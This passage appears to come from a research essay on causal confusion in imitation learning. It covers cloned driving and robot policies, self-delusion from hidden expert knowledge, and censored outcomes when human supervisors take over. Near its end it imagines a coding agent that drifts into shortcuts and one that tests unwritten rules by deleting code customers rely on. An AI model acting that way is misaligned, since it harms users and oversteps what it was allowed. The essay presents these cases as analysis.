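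On a two-legged walker, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. On Hopper, the adversary alone raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though the new policy's error in predicting the expert's actions on test data was more than ten times larger. The policy with the lower test error falls over sooner, so an engineer who selected by that error would have chosen the worse policy.

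Wen and colleagues also ran the graph search of de Haan and colleagues on four of the robots. It did worse than DAgger with 100 queries on all four, probably because it failed to split the many joint positions into separate causes. So the graph search's earlier advantage over DAgger may not extend much beyond simple tasks. Wen and colleagues' own method did not yet significantly improve results when the input was images.

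### Is it confusion about causes, or distribution shift?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that these failures have little to do with causal inference. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the learner could see everything that mattered, including the previous action, so there was no confounding in the technical sense, and P(action | situation) equals P(action | do(situation)). With unlimited data covering every situation and a policy flexible enough to match the expert, plain cloning would find the right answer.

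On their account, the trouble is distribution shift caused by feedback. The previous action predicts the next one so well that an imperfect policy comes to lean on it. The few errors that remain are concentrated at the moments when the driver changes from one action to another. Once the policy is driving, a mistaken touch of the brake becomes part of its next input, which makes it brake again. How to cure this depends on whether the policy can match the expert and on where the expert has been:

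| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Did the expert visit the situations the learner reaches? | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed with enough data | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | The same demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who answers in the learner's situations, as in DAgger |

In the Goldilocks regime, there is a number C such that the learner is never in any situation more than C times as often as the expert was. If a learner spends 10% of its time close to the kerb and the expert spent 0.1%, C is at least 100. If e is the error rate on the expert's data and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause, plain cloning adds a loss of at most CueT over T steps. This bound grows in proportion to T, but C may be huge.

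Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE to remove C. These methods run the learner in a simulator to find the states it tends to reach, then give the expert's demonstrations from those states more weight in training. The expert doesn't have to answer any new questions. If the weights are accurate, the bound falls to about ueT.

As evidence, they report that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert on most of seven standard tasks, including MountainCar and Hopper. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning to be weak, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. These results are a serious objection to the earlier experiments, but they also mean these tasks left little room to show whether ALICE helps.

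I don't think the two sides disagree much about what happens in the car.

In both accounts, the policy relies on a sign that was reliable while the expert was driving but not afterwards. They disagree about whether a company should pay for more demonstrations or for some way of testing the policy outside them. In the brake-light example, only 20 of the 36,000 moments show the light without the pedestrian or the pedestrian without the light. Ten times as much driving would supply 200 such moments, and a flexible network might learn from them. But they would still be one moment in 1,800, and no careful driver would record a pedestrian close ahead with the light off and the car still at full speed. More data helps when it includes enough moments in which the sign and the cause don't occur together, and the 100 hours that Codevilla and colleagues used evidently didn't. Both sides also accept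 that no amount of data is enough if the real cause was never recorded.

### What newer robots and cars do with history

For a long time, the usual remedy was to withhold past observations from the policy. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) reports that using a single frame was still the preferred way to avoid causal confusion. Its system needs several frames to follow another vehicle, so it masks parts of the scene irrelevant to the task. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that most of the best robot policies use only the current observation, which means that a robot running one can't remember which drawers it has already searched.

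Newer results suggest that including history does less harm than it used to. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that longer histories caused no catastrophic drop in performance, given a suitable architecture and enough data. This is roughly what Spencer and colleagues would predict. In *RoboTTT* (2026), a policy pretrained with 8,000 steps of context scored 63% higher on task completion than the same model pretrained with 1,000.

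Sobol Mark and colleagues found that action chunking also helps, because a policy that must predict its next 50 actions gains little from copying the last one. But a large gap remained between policies with a full history and a policy given the true state of the task. In one task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code, and the researchers trained the network to output the number of buttons pressed so far. Its count became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs the accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. They therefore use a vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and give the policy only those. On four real tasks, this raised the success rate by 70% over the best alternative.

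A more recent experiment shows how hard it can be to remove a misleading sign. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested a simulated robot that has to move a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 frames, spread evenly over the time since the start. When they made the robot pause twice for five seconds, it succeeded in 16 of 50 trials, down from 47, and nearly all the failures came from pressing the button too early. When they kept the pauses out of its memory, it succeeded almost as often as it had without them.

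The robot had learned to use elapsed time as a measure of progress. The demonstrations ran at a steady pace, so time alone predicted the number of completed moves 89% of the time. When only the time stamps were changed, the robot stopped early with a faster clock and made extra moves with a slower one, as expected. But a policy trained without time stamps still managed only 21 successes with pauses, because the frames from the pauses took up room in its memory. Adding pauses to the training data did not solve the problem and made the robot worse at counting. Letting the memory advance only when something in the scene had changed recovered at least half of the lost successes.

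In driving, the car's own motion is the most persistent sign of the driver's decision. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can get competitive driving scores using only the car's state and the route instructions. Some designers now process the scene separately from the car's motion, as in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025).

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane in a simulator, and 58.1% of the planned paths ran into them. A simple classifier could detect the obstacles in the model's internal representation almost without error, but the model's planned speed depended mostly on how fast the car had been going. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the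 planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras.

In 24 closed-loop test scenes, a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The model hit the car in 13 of them. When Cercola and colleagues fed the stopped car's exact position into the step that generates the path, without any retraining, all the collisions disappeared, so the model was able to brake. These experiments show what the model's plans depend on, but not how training produced that dependence. Part of the cause is probably that human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed, so logs contain few moments when the car's recent speed is a bad guide to what to do next. Because such moments are rare, tests on logged driving also miss the fault.

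### Signs that come from the supervisor

A person who supervises a system adds signs of their decisions that will be missing when the system acts alone. The examples below are inferences from the mechanism, not experimental findings.

Driver-assistance systems commonly measure torque on the steering wheel to check that the driver is holding it. Wang and Zhou found that drivers often begin to brake or steer before the system switches off. If torque is among the inputs, a model trained on these moments could learn to change course in response to the driver's pull on the wheel rather than to a cyclist ahead. It would still do well on held-out logs, because they contain the same pulls. In a driverless car nobody pulls the wheel, so the model would act as it does when a driver sees no need to intervene.

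Language models could pick up similar signs from a user's wording. People tend to write "are you sure?" when they have already spotted a mistake, so this question often comes just before a correction in the records. A model might learn to look for errors when it is asked and to carry on when it isn't, but as an agent it would seldom be asked. The position of a programmer's cursor may be a similar sign, because programmers usually put the cursor where they have already decided something needs to change.

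A model might also mistake a pause for the cause of the human's decision. Zhang and An mention an operator's pause as one reason real robots wait. If supervisors tend to pause a robot when it is about to drop something, a policy could learn to move carefully after a pause rather than when its grip is poor.

A company can test for this kind of reliance by changing the sign and keeping everything else the same, as Zhang and An did with the clock. For example, it could replay recorded moments with the torque set to zero and see whether the planned path still avoids the cyclist. Deleting torque from the inputs might not remove the reliance, because the driver's pull also shows in the car's path over the last half second.

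## What if the human knew something the data does not show?

A driver slows down on a clear road because she has heard a siren. The car's cameras record the slowing but not the sound. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the similar example of horns and screeching tyres, which cameras and lidar (a laser distance sensor) do not record. For the policy that relied on the brake light, the pedestrian was visible in the same picture. Here the cause is missing from the data, so a longer recording of the same kind will miss it too.

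### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a choice between two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A record of 100 rounds would show that each box was opened about 50 times and that the expert won 100 prizes, but not what the expert knew.

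A model that learns to predict this record learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both are true of the expert. But when the model chooses for itself, it has no information about which box holds the prize, so it picks one at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Over 100 rounds, it would find about 50 prizes.

Bayes' rule shows where the certainty comes from. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that gets opened. If the model's own choice of box 1 counts as a choice by the expert, then

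P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. They belong in the calculation if the expert chose, because the position of the prize decided the choice. A model that picks at random is equally likely to open box 1 wherever the prize is. Its choice is therefore an intervention, do(a = 1), and those two chances drop out:

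P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½ / (½ + ½) = ½

The chance of a prize is then also ½, which is correct. Ortega and colleagues call the first result a self-delusion. Once the model has also seen a result o, the two calculations are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which treats the choice of action as evidence. The results of a model's actions can tell it something about the world, but the fact that it took them cannot.

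Over several turns, this mistake can make the model more confident in an action that has failed. In a second example, the best of five levers pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. That result is three times as likely if some other lever is the best one. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull becomes evidence for lever 3, because the expert is six times as likely to pull a lever when it is the best. Together, the pull and the result double the odds of lever 3 against each other lever, so the probability that it is the best rises from 20% to 33%. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, that probability falls to about 8%.

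Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each calculation. With the wrong calculation, the agent settled on the best lever in only one run, and in another it pulled the same bad lever 19 times. With the right calculation, it chose the best lever for at least eight of the last ten pulls in all three runs.

A language model's own text can mislead it in the same way. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and continues accordingly. This may be partly why language models so often build on their own mistakes.

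### Training with an expert who knows

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose keeping the expert available during training, as DAgger does. The model carries out its own choices, and at each turn the expert, who knows the hidden factor, says what they would have done. This training signal is called counterfactual because the expert's action never happened. A factual signal trains the model's predictions of results by comparing them with what did happen.

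In a version of the box game with a second try, the model might open box 1, find a frog, and learn that the expert would now open box 2. After enough rounds, it would switch boxes whenever it found a frog. It could not have learned this from the demonstrations, because the expert never finds a frog.

Ortega and colleagues need the expert for a different reason, though. DAgger addresses unfamiliar situations, and its advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when the data omits something the expert knew, the bias remains no matter how capable the model is or how much data it has.

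Ortega and colleagues describe learning an adaptive policy from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem. If the model picks a different action from the expert's, the recording cannot show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that recording. Some assumption about the hidden factor has to come from outside the data.

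Douglas and colleagues tried retraining the model on its own attempts, which requires no expert. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct positions in every game. The correct positions of the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. A model trained on the experts' games could learn ten positions at best, yet it predicted success far too confidently. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. This removed most of the false confidence, reducing the gap between its predictions and the true chances, measured as a KL divergence, from 1.39 to 0.18. But retraining could not supply the five missing positions, and accuracy hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

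Self-delusion matters less when the recorded observations reveal the hidden factor. Suppose the model can hear the frog croak and correctly tell which box the sound comes from nine times in ten. If it always opens the other box, it wins 90% of the time, while the faulty calculation predicts 100%. If it can locate the croak 99 times in 100, the error is negligible. Ortega and colleagues accept that many practical domains may be like this, which matters for systems with good sensors or long written context.

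### When is copying possible at all?

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give an exact condition in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. Their main example is motorway traffic filmed by drones. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also uses. In a simplified version, the traffic situation and the light each take one of two values, independently and with equal probability, and the driver should speed up exactly when the two match. The driver sees both and always scores 1. Any policy that can't see the light scores 0.5 on average, even if it perfectly copies how often drivers speed up in each traffic situation.

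The condition uses a causal diagram with every arrow that leaves the human's action removed. Any remaining link between the action and the outcome comes from something that influences both. Copying is guaranteed to reproduce the expert's results if and only if some set of inputs that the policy can see blocks all of these links. The policy should then copy how the expert acts given those inputs. The tail light breaks the condition because it affects both the driver and the outcome, and no recorded input blocks that link.

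A hidden cause that affects only the action does no harm. If drivers in a good mood change lanes slightly earlier, and this makes no difference to the journey, a policy that sometimes changes lanes early at random will do as well as they do.

Recording more variables can even make imitation worse. In another version of the motorway example, the light affects the outcome only through the driver, but a car on the left brakes in response to both the light and the weather, and the weather affects the outcome. A policy given only the speed of the car in front came within 0.002 of the expert's results, while a clone also given the left car's braking was off by 0.29. When the left car brakes although the light is off, bad weather is the more likely reason, so the light and the weather are no longer independent once the braking is taken into account. The driver's actions followed the light and were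 therefore also related to the weather, but a clone without access to the light can't reproduce that relationship.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the probabilities in the data sometimes make imitation possible where the diagram alone doesn't guarantee it. For example, if the action affects the outcome only through a recorded quantity, a policy can aim to reproduce that quantity. But a company can use these results only if it knows roughly what its records leave out. The theory also covers only a single decision.

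### Working out the hidden factor along the way

In a longer task, the results of early actions may reveal what the expert knew. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) asked in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* which learners can use these results. They ran the five-lever game for 2,000 pulls with two learners that calculated their probabilities exactly. The off-policy learner treated its past pulls as if the expert had made them, and the on-policy learner treated them as interventions.

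The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. At some settings the off-policy learner did too, but at others it picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, and that lever was the right one only one time in five. A small change in the settings could make it fail. It succeeded over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. This fits the arithmetic above. A pull by a nearly perfect expert is very strong evidence, so a learner that mistakes its own pulls for the expert's gets stuck more firmly.

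Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two simulated running robots. Each robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert could see from the start. One learner was told only whether it was above or below the target, and the other saw the target after 200 steps. Giving the learners a history of the last five steps made plain cloning worse but caused no sharp decline with DAgger. This is another reason to be wary of history, besides the risk that learners copy previous actions.

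In their theory, an on-policy learner's average performance approaches the expert's over a long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden factor and early mistakes can be repaired. An off-policy learner's early mistakes may lower its performance for the rest of the run. The history helps neither learner if the hidden factor changes at every step and leaves no trace.

Some hidden factors are unknown to the expert as well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline ticket prices. An expert sets the profit margin knowing about the season and special events, which the data omit. The price also moves with operating costs, which the expert doesn't know at the time. A good copy of the expert should infer the season from past prices but ignore the disturbance from costs, whereas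 plain cloning reproduces the effects of both.

Their method assumes that the disturbance at one moment is unrelated to the disturbance k steps earlier. Events from at least k steps ago are then unrelated to the current disturbance but still help predict the current situation, so statisticians would call them an instrument. The method first trains a model to predict recent history from older history, then trains the policy on these predictions instead of the real recent history. In the ticket task and on three simulated robots, it did better than the other methods tested, including cloning with and without history.

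This method works without an expert on call, but only if the disturbance simply adds to the expert's intended action and someone knows k or an upper limit for it, which the data generally cannot confirm. When k was 20 in the ticket task, the method did little better than one that did not try to infer the expert's private knowledge. Its guarantee still lets the loss grow with the square of the task's length. Part of that loss depends on how much of the expert's knowledge cannot be inferred from the history, and more data would not remove that part.

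### Records of somebody finding out

All these experts knew something from the start that the learner didn't. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the experts had to experiment to find out what they needed to know, and the data included their experiments.

Each episode had a new network of causes among five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learner trained on recordings of the expert by behaviour cloning. D never influenced E in training, even indirectly, but in the tests E depended mainly on D, and the learner had to discover this through its own experiments.

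The learner earned close to the highest possible reward. It matched the expert's choices more closely than four simpler rules did, including two based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that mattered, the learner also experimented correctly on sets of variables it had never seen together in training.

This is a strong reply to the view that recorded data can teach only correlations, but it doesn't contradict the calculation with the boxes. The expert in these recordings follows the same plan of experiments whatever the network is. P(a | θ) is therefore the same for every θ and cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the model treats its own actions as the expert's. The expert's later choices depend on the network only through recorded results. Likewise, in the box game, a model could safely copy an expert who doesn't know where the prize is,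 opens a box, and tries the other one after finding a frog.

The disagreement therefore turns on whether the record shows people finding things out or only acting on what they already know.

Lampinen and colleagues' result has other conditions too. The learner must be able to experiment when it is in use, since watching alone was not enough. The learner also had so much data that it never saw the same episode twice, and the networks were small and had no feedback loops.

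In a harder task, the learner had to discover whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It learned and generalised much more readily when it was trained to predict explanations, such as a sentence stating that shape was the relevant feature. In a related experiment, the rewarded object stood out in all three features, so the actions alone could not show which one mattered. Learners trained on explanations about shape later chose by shape, which shows that a written explanation can supply information missing from a record of actions.

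The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always the first or second. Chinchilla could then discover that the third feature mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well on the first two features, so the result better reflects what a good prompt can achieve than what a typical one does.

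### Do language models learn to explore?

Other results are mixed. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which cloned agents learned the causal structures they saw in training but failed on new ones. According to *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), language models can choose well when they have enough information but struggle to gather it. Rewarding a model for trying something new brought it much closer to an expert algorithm.

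Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct later test in *When Greedy Wins*. They fine-tuned two small versions of the language model Qwen 2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on records of an algorithm playing a game with five options. The algorithm gives a bonus to options it has tried less often and uses only the results so far, so its records contain all the information that guided its choices. The larger model was trained on 50-step games but played 300-step games just as well as the algorithm, choosing the best option 81.3% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the algorithm.

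However, the fine-tuned model permanently abandoned the best option by step 50 in 6.2% of games, compared with 3.1% for the algorithm and none for the model before fine-tuning. The comparison with the algorithm is weak because it rests on four games against two, out of 64. A model trained by reinforcement learning to match the algorithm's choices did so in 7.8% of games. Chen and colleagues think the records contain too few examples of exploration, which the many examples of repeating a good choice easily outweigh. Also, a model fine-tuned on games with rewards of 0 or 1 often miscalculated when it met negative rewards.

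Writing out reasoning helps, but perhaps not everywhere. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that thinking models explored more to reduce uncertainty, but almost never did so when the payoffs kept changing. The models in these tests are well behind current ones, so the results are better evidence of what this kind of training favours than of what language models can do today.

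### The deadline, the customer and the unwritten rules

Suppose a programmer using a copilot knows about a deadline that appears nowhere in the code. In this invented example, half the tasks are urgent, and programmers choose a quick fix over a thorough one 90% of the time when the task is urgent and 10% of the time when it isn't. A model trained on their choices proposes a quick fix half the time, and the programmer usually rejects it when the task isn't urgent.

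As an agent, the model would apply its first quick fix itself. If it then treats that fix as a programmer's choice, its estimate of the probability of a deadline rises from 50% to 90%, even though nobody told it to hurry. The chance that it takes another shortcut at the next similar choice rises from 50% to 82%. Stating the due date in the task description would largely solve the problem, just as a reliable croak does in the box game.

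A customer's needs can be hard to infer from the record. A programmer may keep some ugly old code because one important customer still sends files in an outdated format. That need affects both the programmer's decision and whether the software works, so if nothing in the record reveals it, Zhang and colleagues' condition fails. The programmer's taste in variable names is also hidden, but a model can copy it imperfectly without breaking the software.

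Some records show a programmer searching for whatever still uses the old format, running a test, or asking a colleague before deleting anything. An agent could learn from these records to do the same, especially if the programmer wrote down why. But people who already know the unwritten rules have no reason to investigate them. The most experienced users may therefore leave the fewest examples of checking, and newcomers' records might be more useful for teaching an agent to check.

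An agent that has learned to experiment still should not test every rule by breaking it. It could find out that a customer needs the old format by deleting the code that supports it and waiting for the complaint, but it would do better to ask first. It will learn this from the records only if they include people asking.

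## What does a log leave out when a person could step in?

When a driver brakes because the assistance system seems to be heading for a parked van, the log shows a car that stopped in time. It doesn't show whether the system would have hit the van, braked a moment later or steered round it. In the case of the siren, the log lacked the driver's reason, but here even a complete record of what the driver saw and thought wouldn't supply the missing outcome, because the driver braked before the system could finish its own action.

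### One outcome per moment

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. For each moment in the log, let A be 1 if the driver takes over and 0 if the system carries on. Let Y(1) be 1 if a takeover at that moment would end in a crash and 0 if it wouldn't, and let Y(0) be the same for the system carrying on. Each moment has both values, but the log contains only one of them:

Y = A · Y(1) + (1 − A) · Y(0)

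When the driver takes over, A is 1 and the second term disappears. Y(0) is then a censored outcome, like that of a patient who leaves a medical trial before the doctors learn whether the treatment worked. A company that wants to remove the driver needs to know how often Y(0) is 1 over all moments, including the censored ones:

P(Y(0) = 1) = P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0) · P(A = 0) + P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1) · P(A = 1)

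The log provides every factor on the right except P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1), the chance that the system would have crashed at the moments when the driver took over. If the driver is good, a crash was most likely at those moments.

Cases in which the person didn't step in can sometimes be used to estimate what would have happened without intervention in similar cases. Suppose a car approaches a queue of traffic 200 times. The driver takes over 150 times and lets the system carry on 50 times, and one of those 50 approaches ends in a crash. If the 50 are typical of all 200, each represents four approaches, so the system alone would have crashed about four times. In general, each case in which the system carried on is weighted by 1/P(A = 0 | X = x), where A = 0 means that the person did not step in and X is the recorded situation.

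This calculation needs two conditions. Among moments that look the same in the log, the driver's choice must be unrelated to what the system would have done. That is doubtful here, because the driver may have let the car continue those 50 times after feeling it begin to brake. The other condition is called overlap:

P(A = 0 | X = x) > 0 for every situation x that the system will meet alone

If the driver always takes over when a child runs into the road, the probability that the system carries on is zero, and the log has no cases of it doing so. Ten times as many miles with the same driver would add more takeovers but still no such cases. No method can estimate the outcome of an action from a log that never contains it, so any estimate must also rely on something else, such as a simulator, a test track or an assumption that the system treats children as it treats cyclists. Weak overlap is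 nearly as bad, because if the driver lets the system carry on only once in a thousand times, that one case has to represent all thousand.

If a driver always steps in before danger, the log never shows how the system handles it, so better supervision makes this gap larger. A software company can often run a rejected code edit later in a copy of the project, but a carmaker cannot recreate the exact road situation in which the driver took over.

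### Two crashes and a hundred takeovers

Even where overlap fails, a log can still give a range for the answer. In a hypothetical example, a fleet of supervised cars drives a million miles with 100 takeovers and 2 crashes, neither of which followed a takeover. If each takeover prevented at most one crash and nothing else changed, the cars alone would have had between 2 and 102 crashes. The low figure assumes that no takeover prevented a crash, and the high figure assumes that every takeover did.

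That range is too wide to be very useful. Engineers can narrow it by replaying each takeover in a simulator with the system left in control. If they find that 6 of the takeovers prevented a crash, the estimate is 8.

| What the 100 takeovers prevented | Crashes by the cars alone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| 6 crashes, as the replay found | 8 |
| 11 crashes, because the replay missed 5 | 13 |
| 100 crashes | 102 |

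The replay's errors matter most among the 94 takeovers it classified as harmless. If only 5 of those classifications are wrong, the estimate rises from 8 to 13. The replay can also make the estimate too high, for instance by simulating a collision that the other driver would have avoided.

The upper limit depends on the assumption that each takeover prevented at most one crash. That assumption is reasonable when the driver hands back control within seconds. It is less reasonable when the driver takes over at the start of a long construction zone and drives all the way through, because the system alone might have crashed several times there.

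The system was driving in both crashes and neither followed a takeover, so the calculation still counts both when it removes the driver. If one had followed a takeover, perhaps because a startled driver swerved, the system alone might have avoided it, and the range would be 1 to 101.

The upper limit depends most on the assumption that nothing else changed, which is also the assumption least likely to hold. It means the cars alone would drive on the same roads, in the same weather, with the same software, and that the driver affected safety only by taking over. Suppose instead that a tenth of the driverless miles are in conditions where the supervisors used to switch the system off. If the system alone crashes 100 times per million miles there and 8 times elsewhere, the overall rate is about 17 per million miles. If it crashes 2,000 times per million miles there, the overall rate is about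 207, twice the supposed upper limit.

Even if every assumption held, a count of 8 could arise by chance from a true rate anywhere between about 3.5 and 16 crashes per million miles.

### Why drivers take over

Most takeovers have little to do with danger. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent cars to Porsche employees, who commuted for a week with a system that controls speed but not steering. After each takeover, the drivers recorded a spoken explanation on a phone. The 17 drivers with usable data took over 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

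With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the takeovers came from a personal preference, such as wanting to go faster round a bend. Another 12.3% corrected wrong information from the sensors or the map. Schwager and colleagues add these and conclude that 66.0% of the takeovers would have been unnecessary if the system had received perfect inputs and matched each driver's preferences.

This count defines takeovers broadly, including changes to the set speed that drivers make with a lever while the system stays on. Drivers most often stepped in because they wanted a different speed on a straight road, and in nearly two thirds of those cases they raised the set speed, usually to slightly above the legal limit. A model that treated every such change as correcting a mistake would learn to speed. It would also learn habits specific to individual drivers, since two of the 17 never set the speed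 above the limit.

Another 27.7% of the takeovers happened in traffic that the system could not handle, mostly when the driver had to give way or stop at a red light. These takeovers were necessary, but they mainly reflect a missing function that the system's designers already knew about. The rate of 1.7 minutes comes from one speed-control system on familiar commuter routes, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from a system that also steers.

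Wang and Zhou's larger collection covers 99 car models. In it, 9,863 takeovers, or 60%, came with a turn, a lane change or a stop for a traffic light or sign. Sorting the takeovers was not easy even with the full video. When members of the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, the new labels matched for only 79.4% of them. A carmaker that sorts millions of takeovers automatically will presumably make more mistakes.

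A takeover is weak evidence that the system made an error, and a drop in takeovers is weak evidence that it improved. Takeovers may drop because drivers have grown used to the system's style or stopped paying attention. The robotics survey *Physical AI* warns that fewer takeovers do not indicate progress if failures increase.

### Late corrections

When a takeover is a response to danger, the danger often grows for a moment after the driver acts. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 of their cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell to a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. They estimate that half of these conflicts took more than about 2.1 seconds to resolve,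 and that about a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

This makes the label "human driving" an unreliable sign of good driving. In the first seconds after a takeover, the log may show a person braking hard to escape a situation that a better driver would have avoided. The data don't prove that the drivers reacted too slowly, because even a prompt driver needs time to slow a car. Wang and Zhou also point out that their data can't establish what would have happened had the system stayed on, so they don't show whether the takeover helped or harmed.

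A correction can also differ from what the driver wanted. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who pressed the accelerator four times while the system slowed the car for two successive speed limits. The driver said afterwards that they would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly. A model that copied the recording would reproduce the four accelerator presses.

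To get closer to what the driver wanted, the researchers extend each correction backwards by up to three seconds of travel and average it with the speed the system had chosen. They limit the extension so that a long correction doesn't overwrite too much of the previous speed plan, and they average the speeds because drivers tend to overreact. They also note that ordinary drivers are inconsistent and may step in at one bend on their commute every day but never at a similar bend further on.

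### When nobody objects

A driver's silence can count as approval only while the driver is watching.

In an invented example, an attentive driver would object to one in every thousand of a system's manoeuvres, but the real driver is watching only 60% of the time. Over a million manoeuvres, the driver objects to 600 and misses 400. A company that treated silence as approval would label 40% of the bad manoeuvres as good, even though these errors would make up only about 0.04% of the manoeuvres labelled good.

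Research on real drivers gives reason to expect such gaps. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday driving and found that drivers tend to shift their attention away from the road when a Level 2 system is on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, followed drivers of a Volvo with the Level 2 system Pilot Assist for a month. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using the system than when driving unassisted. Some did so while still passing the car's attention checks, which a nudge of the steering wheel every few seconds can satisfy.

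Attention also changes with experience. In an earlier trial, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, which covers 29 people over four weeks, reports such a rise in two of its three groups. The third group was often distracted from the beginning. The samples are small and cover only one make of car, but they suggest that a user's failure to step in may be weaker evidence of approval once the user is experienced.

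The car's own driver monitoring does not necessarily solve the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined two fatal crashes of Ford cars in 2024. In both, the hands-free Level 2 system BlueCruise was on and the car hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour, with no recorded braking or steering by either the driver or the system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the direction of one driver's gaze over the last five seconds before the crash, in San Antonio:

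| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Infotainment screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Infotainment screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Infotainment screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver watched the road for one second out of five. Each glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive. In the last 30 seconds, the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. If the stationary car had been one lane over, the log would have shown an uneventful stretch of motorway and an attentive driver.

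In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and probably using a phone. The monitoring camera recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. When investigators had a test driver hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel and look at it, the system classified this as looking at the road every time.

Some of this depends on how the monitoring system is designed. The European safety programme Euro NCAP expects a system to add up a driver's glances away from the road, raise an alert when they total ten seconds within any 30, and reset only after the driver has looked at the road for two full seconds. But the NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poorly suited to watching over automation, and evidence that drivers may disengage when they consider a situation less risky. If so, the errors they miss are concentrated on roads that look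 easy, such as an open motorway at night, where a company would otherwise have the most confidence in its data.

### Where people switch the system on

Drivers also decide when to use the system, and the log contains no system driving from the times when it was off. If drivers switch it off in heavy rain or on confusing roads, the log shows the system mainly in easier conditions. Overlap fails for the conditions that are missing, even if no driver ever takes over.

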